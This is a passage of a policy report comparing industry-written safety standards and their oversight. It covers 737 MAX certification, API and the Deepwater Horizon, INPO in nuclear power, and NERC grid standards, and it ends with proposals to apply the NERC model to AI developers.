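The standards, all written or issued by the FAA, were wrong about how pilots respond and weak on modified aircraft. The NTSB concluded that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond promptly and correctly, without clear directions on how to account for several alarms at once. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The rules for modified aircraft allowed Boeing to assess each change to the 737 separately, and the guidance on when a change was large enough to need a new type certificate dealt mainly with structure and ignored software. According to AVweb, the Transportation Department inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, similarly found that FAA guidance did not deal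 adequately with new technology in existing models.

Boeing also applied good standards badly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances where Boeing's process fell short of ARP4754A. Boeing never assessed MCAS as one complete function, although ARP4754A had guidance for doing so. It spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts of the previous model's analysis. It also relied on pilots as the main protection against a malfunction before trying to design the hazard out, contrary to its own instructions for safe design.

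The checking failed at both the FAA and Boeing. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. The review team believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. In 2015 a member of Boeing's unit asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a member raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the House committee found that nobody in the unit had passed them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the unit members who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

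The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in that process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (quoted in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its verdict of "regulatory capture" goes further than the conclusions of the other three investigations. The emails and test records it cites are stronger evidence than the verdict. They meet much of the test for capture because they connect weak oversight to a company that stood to gain from it. But they concern what Boeing disclosed and how the FAA supervised it, and do not show Boeing shaping a standard in its own favor while it was on a committee.

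### The repairs

In November 2020 the FAA allowed a modified MAX to fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the reading climbs steeply. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has examined the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each new member of a design unit like Boeing's, and managers who interfere with members face penalties.

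The act also dealt with standards. It told the FAA to act on the NTSB's recommendation to recheck other airliners whose safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond promptly, and to seek rules requiring manufacturers to assess changes at the level of the whole aircraft. It barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern alerting system, which ranks warnings for the crew. The FAA had excused the MAX from having one after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and too expensive. In 2022, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, in return for other safety improvements.

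The act required a panel of experts to examine ODA units at airliner manufacturers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had reorganised its unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel thought that they could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. It also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

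In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and that September it began returning Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over this job for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. At first Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar, and that in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the whole job for both models. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, describes the decision as the result of an eight-month review.

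Because FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff took turns, the FAA could compare the two directly, although they presumably looked at different aircraft. But every MAX with the original MCAS would have passed a final inspection, because each one matched its approved design. We can therefore infer little from the July decision about whether Boeing's unit would now challenge a dangerous assumption in a new design.

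### Which explanation fits

The findings offer little evidence that industry-written standards caused the crashes. The most dangerous assumption, that pilots would respond within four seconds, came from the FAA. The industry standard ARP4754A called for an assessment that Boeing did not carry out. By 2001 an advisory group had recommended changes to the FAA's 1988 guidance on safety assessments, but the FAA still had not adopted them when it certified the MAX.

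The case did expose a weakness in the industry's methods. Their rigour depends on a severity rating that the manufacturer proposes. DO-178C could not make up for a wrong rating, because the software did what Boeing had specified.

Boeing's checking of its own work explains more of the failure than the standards do. The strongest evidence is that people in Boeing's unit had warnings that the FAA never received. But self-checking does not explain everything. An FAA engineer who relied on the agency's own guidance would also have started by assuming a four-second pilot reaction, and Boeing's designers could have withheld the ten-second test result from any outside checker. Taking work back from Boeing did not guarantee good checking either. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilot reactions during the agency's review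 of the modified MAX. The FAA had also taken over issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate when it approved the Alaska Airlines aircraft that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held the panel, and interior trim hid the mistake.

The fault that best connects these findings is that the FAA had lost much of its ability to judge what it accepted. It had too few engineers who understood MCAS and very few human-factors specialists in its certification service, so it was poorly equipped to question Boeing's claims or its own three-second rule. Keeping more decisions would have helped the FAA only if it had people who could question them. An agency that licensed private evaluators to check AI companies, as some American proposals envisage, would likewise need enough expert staff to repeat some of the evaluators' tests and to notice when the tests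 rested on a bad assumption.

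## Offshore oil and nuclear power: two industry bodies compared

The committees that write aviation's software methods leave lobbying to the manufacturers and their trade associations, but in the oil industry the American Petroleum Institute (API) does both. It writes drilling standards that federal rules cite, and it lobbies the government that decides whether to cite them. Nuclear power companies kept standard-setting separate from lobbying. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set criteria for running a plant well and to inspect plants against them. INPO has the better record, but it also inspected plants, while API did not inspect how companies ran their rigs.

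### API and the Deepwater Horizon

API began in 1919 as a trade association and published its first standard, on the threads of drill pipes, in 1924. It has published nearly 700 since then (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023, *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*). By API's own count, the offshore regulator's rules cited 78 of its more than 500 standards (Van Ryan, 2010, *Setting the Offshore Record Straight*). That regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), was an Interior Department agency that also collected the government's revenue from offshore leases.

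On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was closing up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked more than four million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, the rig's owner Transocean, and Halliburton, which had cemented the well. The cement was supposed to keep oil and gas out, but Halliburton's mixture had repeatedly failed the company's laboratory tests. The crew then lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything would flow in, and continued despite troubling results. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement and none at all for the pressure test.

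*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, also concludes that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised it as a writer of safety standards. An industry representative had told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The commission argued that because the MMS relied on API's standards, their weaknesses had undermined the whole federal regulatory system. The commission's informants knew the industry from the inside, but the chapter does not identify a clause that API's members had watered down. The MMS could also have written its own rules on cement and pressure tests, but it seems to have added little to what the industry gave it. Two weeks after the blowout, the agency finalised a rule on well pressure in API's language, according to *How Oil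 Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a press report reposted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The agency had received two comments on the rule, both favourable, from an industry group and from BP.

The evidence is more specific on safety management systems, which require a company to identify the hazards of its own operations, decide how to control them and check that the controls work. Britain required something similar, called a "safety case", after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The MMS proposed its own version in 1991. API asked for time to write a standard first, and the agency agreed and joined API's committee. The result, Recommended Practice 75, appeared in 1993. According to the Federal Register (1997), the MMS thought the text generally captured what it wanted, and in 1994 promised not to regulate for two years.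 The campaign group Oil Change International, in *API is compromised says deepwater report*, quotes the commission's finding that the first edition did not cover drilling rigs.

The MMS returned to the idea in 2006 and proposed a mandatory rule in 2009. The Offshore Operators Committee and API (2009) objected in a joint letter. In Delimatsis and colleagues' summary, the two groups argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes suited each company's culture better, and that a detailed written plan would not ensure better performance. The government published the final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), in the Federal Register less than six months after the blowout. It made all of Recommended Practice 75 mandatory, 17 years after API had issued it as voluntary guidance.

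This is better evidence of capture than anything in the 737 MAX investigations, because letters and dated decisions connect the lack of a rule to the companies that would have paid for it. But API resisted making the text mandatory more than it resisted the content, which the regulator had helped to write and the commission called a reasonable starting point for a new safety body. It is also unclear whether an earlier rule would have saved the rig, because BP and its contractors already had management systems, and people working under them still failed to tell each other about the risks. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. This suggests that regulation matters, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from other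 differences between the two regions.

API replied that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing "a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Companies had drilled 42,000 wells in the Gulf over 60 years, more than 2,200 of them in deep water. Yet the commission had listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which crews in the Gulf lost control of a well. Such failures were fairly common, although Macondo had by far the worst outcome.

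### A safety centre inside the trade association

The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO and separate from API. In March 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the work the centre publishes.

The government then gave the centre an official role. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had taken over safety from the MMS, required independent auditors to check each company's safety management system. In 2015 it approved the centre to accredit those auditors, and in 2021 the centre was still the only approved accreditor. BSEE's rules also cite several of the centre's documents. By then API's standard was the core of the rule, and a unit of API decided which auditors could check compliance with it.

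Audits improved under this arrangement. In the first round, the auditors' methods varied so much that BSEE could not tell how well many of the systems worked. By the third, the reports were far more consistent. But auditors were still working through a checklist, and the same five parts of the systems accounted for most of the deficiencies in both the second and third rounds. BSEE had also not shown whether the audits were reducing accidents. The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB 2016) called the rules adopted after the spill inadequate and warned that the scheme could become "ineffective industry self-regulation" unless BSEE assessed the audits for itself. Membership is voluntary for companies outside API, and in March 2021 only 11 of about 60 offshore operators belonged. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API had more influence over offshore rules after the disaster than before it.

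BSEE's rule has also lagged behind API's text, citing the 2004 edition of Recommended Practice 75 even after API published a new one in 2019. In its agenda for 2025, BSEE (2025) planned to adopt the newer edition, which covers more ways of managing risk.

### The rules on blowouts, 2016 to 2026

BSEE responded to the blowout with a 2016 well control rule that strengthened the requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The rule also adopted ten newer industry standards, according to *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program.

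In a letter on federal drilling rules, API called requirements beyond its own Standard 53, which covers blowout preventers, "unnecessary" and said they would increase risks. It may have been right about some of them, since a committee of drilling engineers can know more than a regulator. But readers of the letter could not tell whether Standard 53 included everything useful or only what API's members had been willing to accept, because API had written the standard and was also judging the additional requirements.

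API also objected to a requirement that companies use BSEE-approved outside checkers. BSEE dropped the requirement in its 2019 revision of the rule, under the first Trump administration. The revision left most of the 2016 rule in place, but the Interior Department later said it had weakened some safety provisions. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Interior's Rollback Includes Surprise Gift to Oil Industry*, the final text also adopted API standards that had not been in the proposal, so the public had no real chance to comment on them. Environmental groups sued, partly over one of these standards, API Bulletin 92L.

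In 2023 the Biden administration tightened the rule again, requiring companies to send BSEE the qualifications of their outside checkers and to start investigating a failed blowout preventer within 90 days. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to let companies keep the qualifications on file unless it asks for them, and to allow 120 days before an investigation must begin. The changes would save the whole industry an estimated $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year (Federal Register, 2026). They are small, but each would leave the regulator with less information unless it seeks it out. A separate proposal in the Federal Register would revise the monitoring of blowout preventers in the Arctic.

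### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979. Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, continued to write binding rules and inspect plants. The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model and described its workings in 2010, when INPO covered 66 sites run by 26 utilities.

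INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing the report. They watched operators deal with emergencies in a simulator and examined how the plant maintained its equipment, trained its staff and corrected its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to focus on ticking boxes.

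Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, before a larger audience, INPO named only the sites with a 1. Other companies might then lend staff to a struggling site. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

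The grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. The owners insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged less for sites with the best grades. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. No owner had tried leaving INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

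INPO could also afford to hire people who understood what they were inspecting. It had about 400 employees, matched the industry's salaries and spent $99 million in 2010. The utilities paid for this according to how many reactors they owned. A public agency such as the FAA has tighter limits on what it can pay.

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where staff slept on the job. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, sent letters and scheduled more visits, but the owner's response did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had failed for years before the shutdown, but INPO's criticism then had consequences for managers whom the NRC could not dismiss.

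### What the plants' record can show

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by 2010 the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

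It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities' own culture and the NRC as well as INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the people who run the plants.

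The absence of another Three Mile Island is limited evidence that INPO made serious accidents less likely. Roughly 100 reactors have run for 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, without one. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only accident rates above about one in 1,500 reactor-years, and at that rate a fleet of 100 reactors would have a serious accident about every 15 years. There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. There is good evidence that INPO helped plants run more reliably, which gives operators fewer emergencies to handle, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a disaster.

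### Why the nuclear companies went further

Comparing two industries that differ in many ways cannot prove which difference mattered, but it can cast doubt on some explanations. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from the usual account of INPO, which is that an accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against every nuclear company. Oil companies faced a similar threat in 2010, when the government halted deepwater drilling, even by companies with no part in the spill, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to half, according to early reports. They still put their safety centre inside API, so a shared threat was not enough to produce a separate body like INPO. The threat to oil companies was probably weaker, though, because the drilling ban ended within months, whereas the nuclear industry barely expanded in the United States for three decades.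 An oil company can also send its rigs to another country, which a utility cannot do with a reactor.

Competition explains part of the gap. In 1979 most utilities sold power in separate territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. Oil companies bid against each other for leases, and Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator, warned that they might not want inspections to reveal their technology to rivals. They can still cooperate when they see the need, and soon after the spill four of the five largest put $1 billion into shared equipment for containing blowouts. Many nuclear plants have sold power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and their owners have stayed in INPO. The lack of competition therefore made INPO easier to start but was not needed to keep it going. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' safety body to which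 Simpson and colleagues address some of their recommendations, also compete directly.

Keeping INPO out of lobbying gave its criticism more weight. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues the industry's case in Washington, so INPO can tell the NRC that a plant is badly run without contradicting its own lobbying. API's staff had to argue that voluntary measures were working while its committees decided what those measures should be. But INPO is still not independent of the industry. Utilities pay for it and sit on its board, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether that compromises its judgement. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, has the opposite complaint. He argues that the big utilities control INPO and have no reason to welcome new competitors, and that INPO pursues safety with no regard to cost.

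The regulator behind each body probably mattered most. The NRC could shut down a plant such as Peach Bottom, and a utility that ignored INPO had to consider that risk. The MMS was supposed to promote offshore production as well as police it, its budget stagnated while deepwater drilling boomed, and it delayed when API asked it to. The commission suggested that the government might eventually require drillers to join a new safety institute, if the institute proved itself. Without such a requirement or pressure from insurers, most offshore operators did not join API's safety centre.

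INPO may now face a test. Camacho reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less, which Nieh has defended by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO is effective partly because of the regulator's presence, the NRC cannot use INPO's results to justify fewer inspections and assume that those results will continue.

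### The case against INPO's secrecy

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out what grade INPO gave it. INPO gives the results only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, though the insurer can see them on its visits. INPO also keeps most of its detailed criteria for members. A campaign group asked the NRC for some INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the criteria are demanding enough or whether INPO is lenient with the companies that fund it.

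INPO's defenders reply that secrecy makes the inspections frank. Plant workers are more likely to admit mistakes to visiting colleagues if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and executives can discuss a bad grade without first calling their lawyers. INPO shares the lessons with other plants without naming the site, and it tells the NRC about serious problems. Some of its work is also public, including *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which is on the NRC's website, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the two bodies wrote jointly.

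Secrecy is easier to defend for advice that goes beyond legal requirements than for the requirements themselves. API's standards are often part of those requirements. Yet according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Big Oil Rules*, when the government proposed to adopt several of them in 2018, it let the public inspect them at an office in Virginia, where officials did not seem to expect visitors. The NRC's rules and most of its inspection reports are public, so people can see what the law requires of a nuclear plant even if they cannot see INPO's opinion of it. But the NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training of plant staff, and fewer federal inspections would leave more of the checking to INPO, whose findings the public cannot read.

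## The power grid: standards drafted by industry and ordered by a regulator

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to cut back. The lines switched off, and their load shifted to other lines, which then overloaded. By evening, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario had no electricity. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the industry's reliability standards. Nobody could fine the company for this, because the standards were voluntary.

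The standards came from a council that utilities had founded in 1968 after an earlier blackout, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Bills to make its standards binding had been before Congress since the late 1990s. The *National Electricity Reliability Act*, a U.S. House bill from two years before the blackout, would have added a section 215 on reliability to the Federal Power Act. Congress passed a section 215 in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certified NERC as the standards writer in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

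FERC can order the industry's standards body to write a standard on a subject FERC chooses, but it cannot write the standard itself. By contrast, the offshore regulator waited for API to write a safety standard, and the toy regulator can only refuse the text it receives.

### Who may do what

Under section 215, FERC can certify only one standards organisation. That organisation must be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, while giving them fair representation. NERC therefore has trustees from outside the companies it regulates, but relies on industry volunteers to draft its standards and vote on them.

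A new standard usually starts with a request, which NERC's Standards Committee accepts or rejects. A drafting team, made up largely of utility engineers, writes a draft. NERC posts it for comment, usually for 45 days, and holds a ballot at the end. If the draft fails, the team revises it and tries again. Once it passes, the trustees decide whether to adopt it and send it to FERC.

FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential" and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. Congress apparently trusted the industry more on engineering than on rules that could hurt a rival. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send it back to NERC. In practice, FERC often approves an imperfect standard and orders NERC to improve it, so that some rule is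 in force in the meantime.

An approved standard binds every company it covers. NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and impose fines. FERC can overturn those fines or fine companies itself. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Neither NERC nor FERC can use section 215 to make anyone build power stations or lines.

### Counting the votes

NERC sorts voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, electricity traders, large and small consumers, and government bodies. Each voter adds a tenth to their segment's weight, up to a maximum of one. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment, ignoring abstentions, and averages the shares by weight. To pass, a standard needs an average of two-thirds, and three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot must take part.

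A company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment where they qualify (NERC, 2026). A group that owns lines, supplies customers, runs power stations and trades electricity can therefore vote in four segments.

The weighting is meant to stop utilities from outvoting everyone else, but it works only if enough of the others vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters in each of those four segments oppose a standard and everyone in the other six supports it. If all ten segments have full weight, the standard gets 76 percent and passes. If the other six have so few voters that their weights add up to only three, it gets 4.6 out of 7, or just under 66 percent, and fails.

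Low participation is a problem. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), from a task force on reforming the process, reports that four of the ten segments have never reached full weight and that the two consumer segments are "chronically undersubscribed". Membership of the voting body fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024. A reform plan now out for comment would merge the two consumer segments and broaden the government segment into a public-interest one. NERC hopes to put the changes to its trustees in spring 2027.

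### When the industry votes no

The industry could once block an order from FERC by voting down every draft, which left NERC with no standard to submit. FERC objected, and in 2010 NERC's trustees approved the first version of what is now Section 321 of NERC's rules. Under the procedure described in NERC slides, if the ballots fail to produce a standard that meets a regulator's order in time, the trustees send the draft back with instructions. The Standards Committee then holds a technical conference, and the industry votes again within 45 days. If two-thirds approve, the standard goes to the trustees in the usual way. If not, the trustees can still send a text to FERC without the industry's consent.

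NERC did not use the rule for over a decade, then used it twice in 2024. The first case concerned solar, wind and battery plants, which can disconnect during brief grid disturbances, and the second concerned power stations in cold weather. The task force took this as evidence that the ordinary process was failing to address urgent risks. Since 2023, another rule has let the trustees order a standard without waiting for FERC.

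### Physical security: 77 days, then three and a half years

On April 16, 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and shot at its transformers for about 20 minutes, disabling 17. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took nearly a month and cost more than $15 million.

FERC did not order a standard until March 7, 2014, after press coverage of the attack and a letter from senators. It gave NERC 90 days. NERC shortened its comment and voting periods and filed the standard, CIP-014, after 77 days. FERC approved it that November. The industry's drafting took less than three of the 19 months between the attack and the approval.

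Writing the standard quickly made it somewhat less rigorous. It covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", and FERC objected that the undefined word "widespread" might let owners leave out critical sites. NERC removed the word in 2015. Owners also assessed which of their own substations were critical, with a check by an outside reviewer, and decided how to protect them. FERC had proposed letting government add sites to an owner's list, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

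In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. FERC then told NERC to examine whether CIP-014 was adequate. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), a set of papers for the trustees, recounts what followed. NERC's staff found that owners were assessing their substations inconsistently, and a team began revising the standard. The revision got 11.67 percent approval in its first ballot, in July 2024, then 47.37 and 57.27 percent in the next two. The trustees could not use Section 321 to break the deadlock because FERC had not ordered a new standard this time. The revision passed on the fourth ballot, in May 2026, with 79.21 percent.

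The drafters did not give way on everything to get those votes. The revision makes owners write down their method and criteria and repeat the assessment every 36 months. Under the old text, owners with no critical sites could wait 60 months, and the drafters refused requests to keep that interval. They were more flexible about which type of short circuit owners must simulate. Some commenters asked whether the standard should require the type that is usually worst, but the drafters let owners choose another if they justify it, reasoning that a different type is sometimes more severe.

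No attack since Metcalf has caused the spreading failure that CIP-014 is meant to prevent, so the delay has left substations exposed but has not led to a known disaster. The Moore County outage was local, and a faster revision would probably not have prevented it.

### Cold weather: twelve years to a binding rule

The delay over cold weather did far more harm. In February 2011 freezing temperatures disabled power stations across Texas and the Southwest, and the Texas grid operator cut power to about 3.2 million customers in rotation. That August, staff from FERC and NERC reported that many generators had not protected their plants against the cold, and that Texas had suffered similar failures in 1989. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered a standard but did not do so in the following decade.

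After another cold spell in 2018, NERC began drafting a cold-weather standard. It had not finished when Winter Storm Uri reached Texas in February 2021. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

A standard could have prevented only part of this. Investigators from FERC and NERC attributed 44 percent of the unplanned outages at power stations to freezing and 31 percent to fuel problems, mainly with natural gas. Section 215 covers power stations but not gas wells or pipelines. The 2011 report had already described the freezing problem at power stations.

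The first cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, nearly 12 years after that report. Four months earlier, another winter storm had forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers. In February 2024, FERC approved two more standards, on emergency operations and planning, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*.

The most demanding standard, EOP-012, covers the power stations themselves. The version the industry approved required them to be able to run in extreme cold, but exempted owners who declared a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and let those owners define the constraint. FERC approved this version in February 2023 so that some standard would be in force, and ordered NERC to replace the owners' discretion with objective criteria. It approved a second version in June 2024, but still found the exemption too loose and gave NERC nine more months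 to tighten it. As that deadline approached, the trustees invoked Section 321, as reported in RTO Insider's *NERC Board Invokes Section 321 Authority for Cold Weather Standard*. FERC approved the third version in September 2025, more than four and a half years after Uri.

This is the clearest case of drafting that weakened a standard. The exemption would have saved money for generators, whose representatives helped write and approve it, and FERC publicly explained its flaws. But the generators had a reasonable point that owners might close some old plants that are expensive to protect, which would leave the grid with less power in the next storm.

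Texas's utility commission, which writes its own rules, moved much faster after Uri. In October 2021 it ordered generators to take a first set of precautions by that December. But Texas had not required such precautions after 2011 either, so the commission's power to write rules helped only once the state had decided to use it.

### What a deadline changes

NERC's recent projects suggest that the industry approves standards much faster when FERC sets a deadline. The table gives the time from each starting point until the industry approved a text.

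| Standard | Starting point | FERC's deadline for a standard | Time to industry approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security, first version | FERC order, March 2014 | 90 days | Under 3 months |
| Monitoring of internal computer networks, extension | FERC order, June 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months |
| Data centres, first phase | NERC project, March 2026 | December 2026 (set in July) | 7 months |
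| Physical security, latest revision | FERC inquiry, December 2022 | None | 3 years 5 months |
| Reporting of sudden losses of solar and similar power | NERC recommendation, November 2020 | None | 5 years 2 months |

Five projects are too few to be conclusive, and FERC may set deadlines for problems that the industry already accepts as urgent. A deadline is also not always enough, since FERC had set one in both cases where the trustees resorted to Section 321.

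The data centre project shows how fast the current process can move. Since 2022, NERC has analysed incidents in which data centres suddenly stopped drawing power, which can destabilise the grid just as a sudden loss of generation can. In March 2026 NERC promised standards by the end of the year. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that promise binding. FERC supported NERC's plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that the industry approved the text in October and NERC sent it to FERC in November.

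The rules became narrower during drafting. NERC's draft criteria in April would have covered data centres and cryptocurrency mines that draw at least 20 megawatts from lines of 60 kilovolts or more. The final text starts at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The change may be sensible, because smaller sites do less damage when they disconnect. The requirement most directly relevant to the incidents is that data centres stay connected through brief disturbances, and in June NERC planned to leave that for a second phase. FERC accepted the phased approach and asked for a plan for the next phase by March 2027.

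### The model's strengths and weaknesses

The best argument for the arrangement is that the people who run the grid know how it fails. NERC's task force says the process has dealt well with the traditional causes of blackouts, including the trees and poor operator training behind the 2003 failure. NERC is judging its own work, but no blackout on that scale has hit the grid since. That is limited evidence, because such blackouts were rare before the standards became binding, and a smaller cascading blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico in September 2011.

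A private body can also serve several governments. The grid crosses the Canadian border, and FERC has no authority over Canadian utilities. Nova Scotia's energy regulator approves NERC's standards for the province under an agreement with NERC and the local utility. If FERC wrote the standards, Canadian provinces would have to adopt an American agency's rules or write their own for the same network.

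NERC's standards are binding, unlike API's voluntary safety standard, and public, unlike INPO's grades. Anyone can read them for free, along with the ballot results and FERC's objections, so readers can trace the cold-weather loophole from the draft to the order that closed it.

Slowness is the most common complaint, and NERC's own regional bodies make it. Mitchell, writing for the Midwestern body in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, says the process can be lengthy and struggles to keep pace with new risks. Companies have to approve the standards they must obey, which pushes drafters towards what two-thirds of the vote will accept. To speed up the process, NERC in 2023 dropped its own rule that it must keep its ANSI accreditation, though it kept most of ANSI's balloting framework. Its staff found that the changes that year saved only a modest amount of time.

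The other complaint is that FERC can only ask again. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FERC "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response". This is slightly overstated, because section 215 lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order. But FERC still cannot write the missing text itself, so each round of EOP-012 went back to the industry. Orders can also pile up. In 2013 FERC withdrew 41 of its earlier instructions to modify standards after finding many of them out of date or redundant.

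### The proposal to copy it for AI

Christopher Covino, an AI policy fellow writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the NERC model would suit AI developers. Congress would have a private body write and enforce standards, and a government agency would approve them and request new ones. Covino suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into such a body. The industry would probably prefer no regulation but might accept this as the lesser evil. Republicans who oppose a new regulator have backed a similar scheme for water utilities. Google's 2026 proposal also cites NERC as a precedent.

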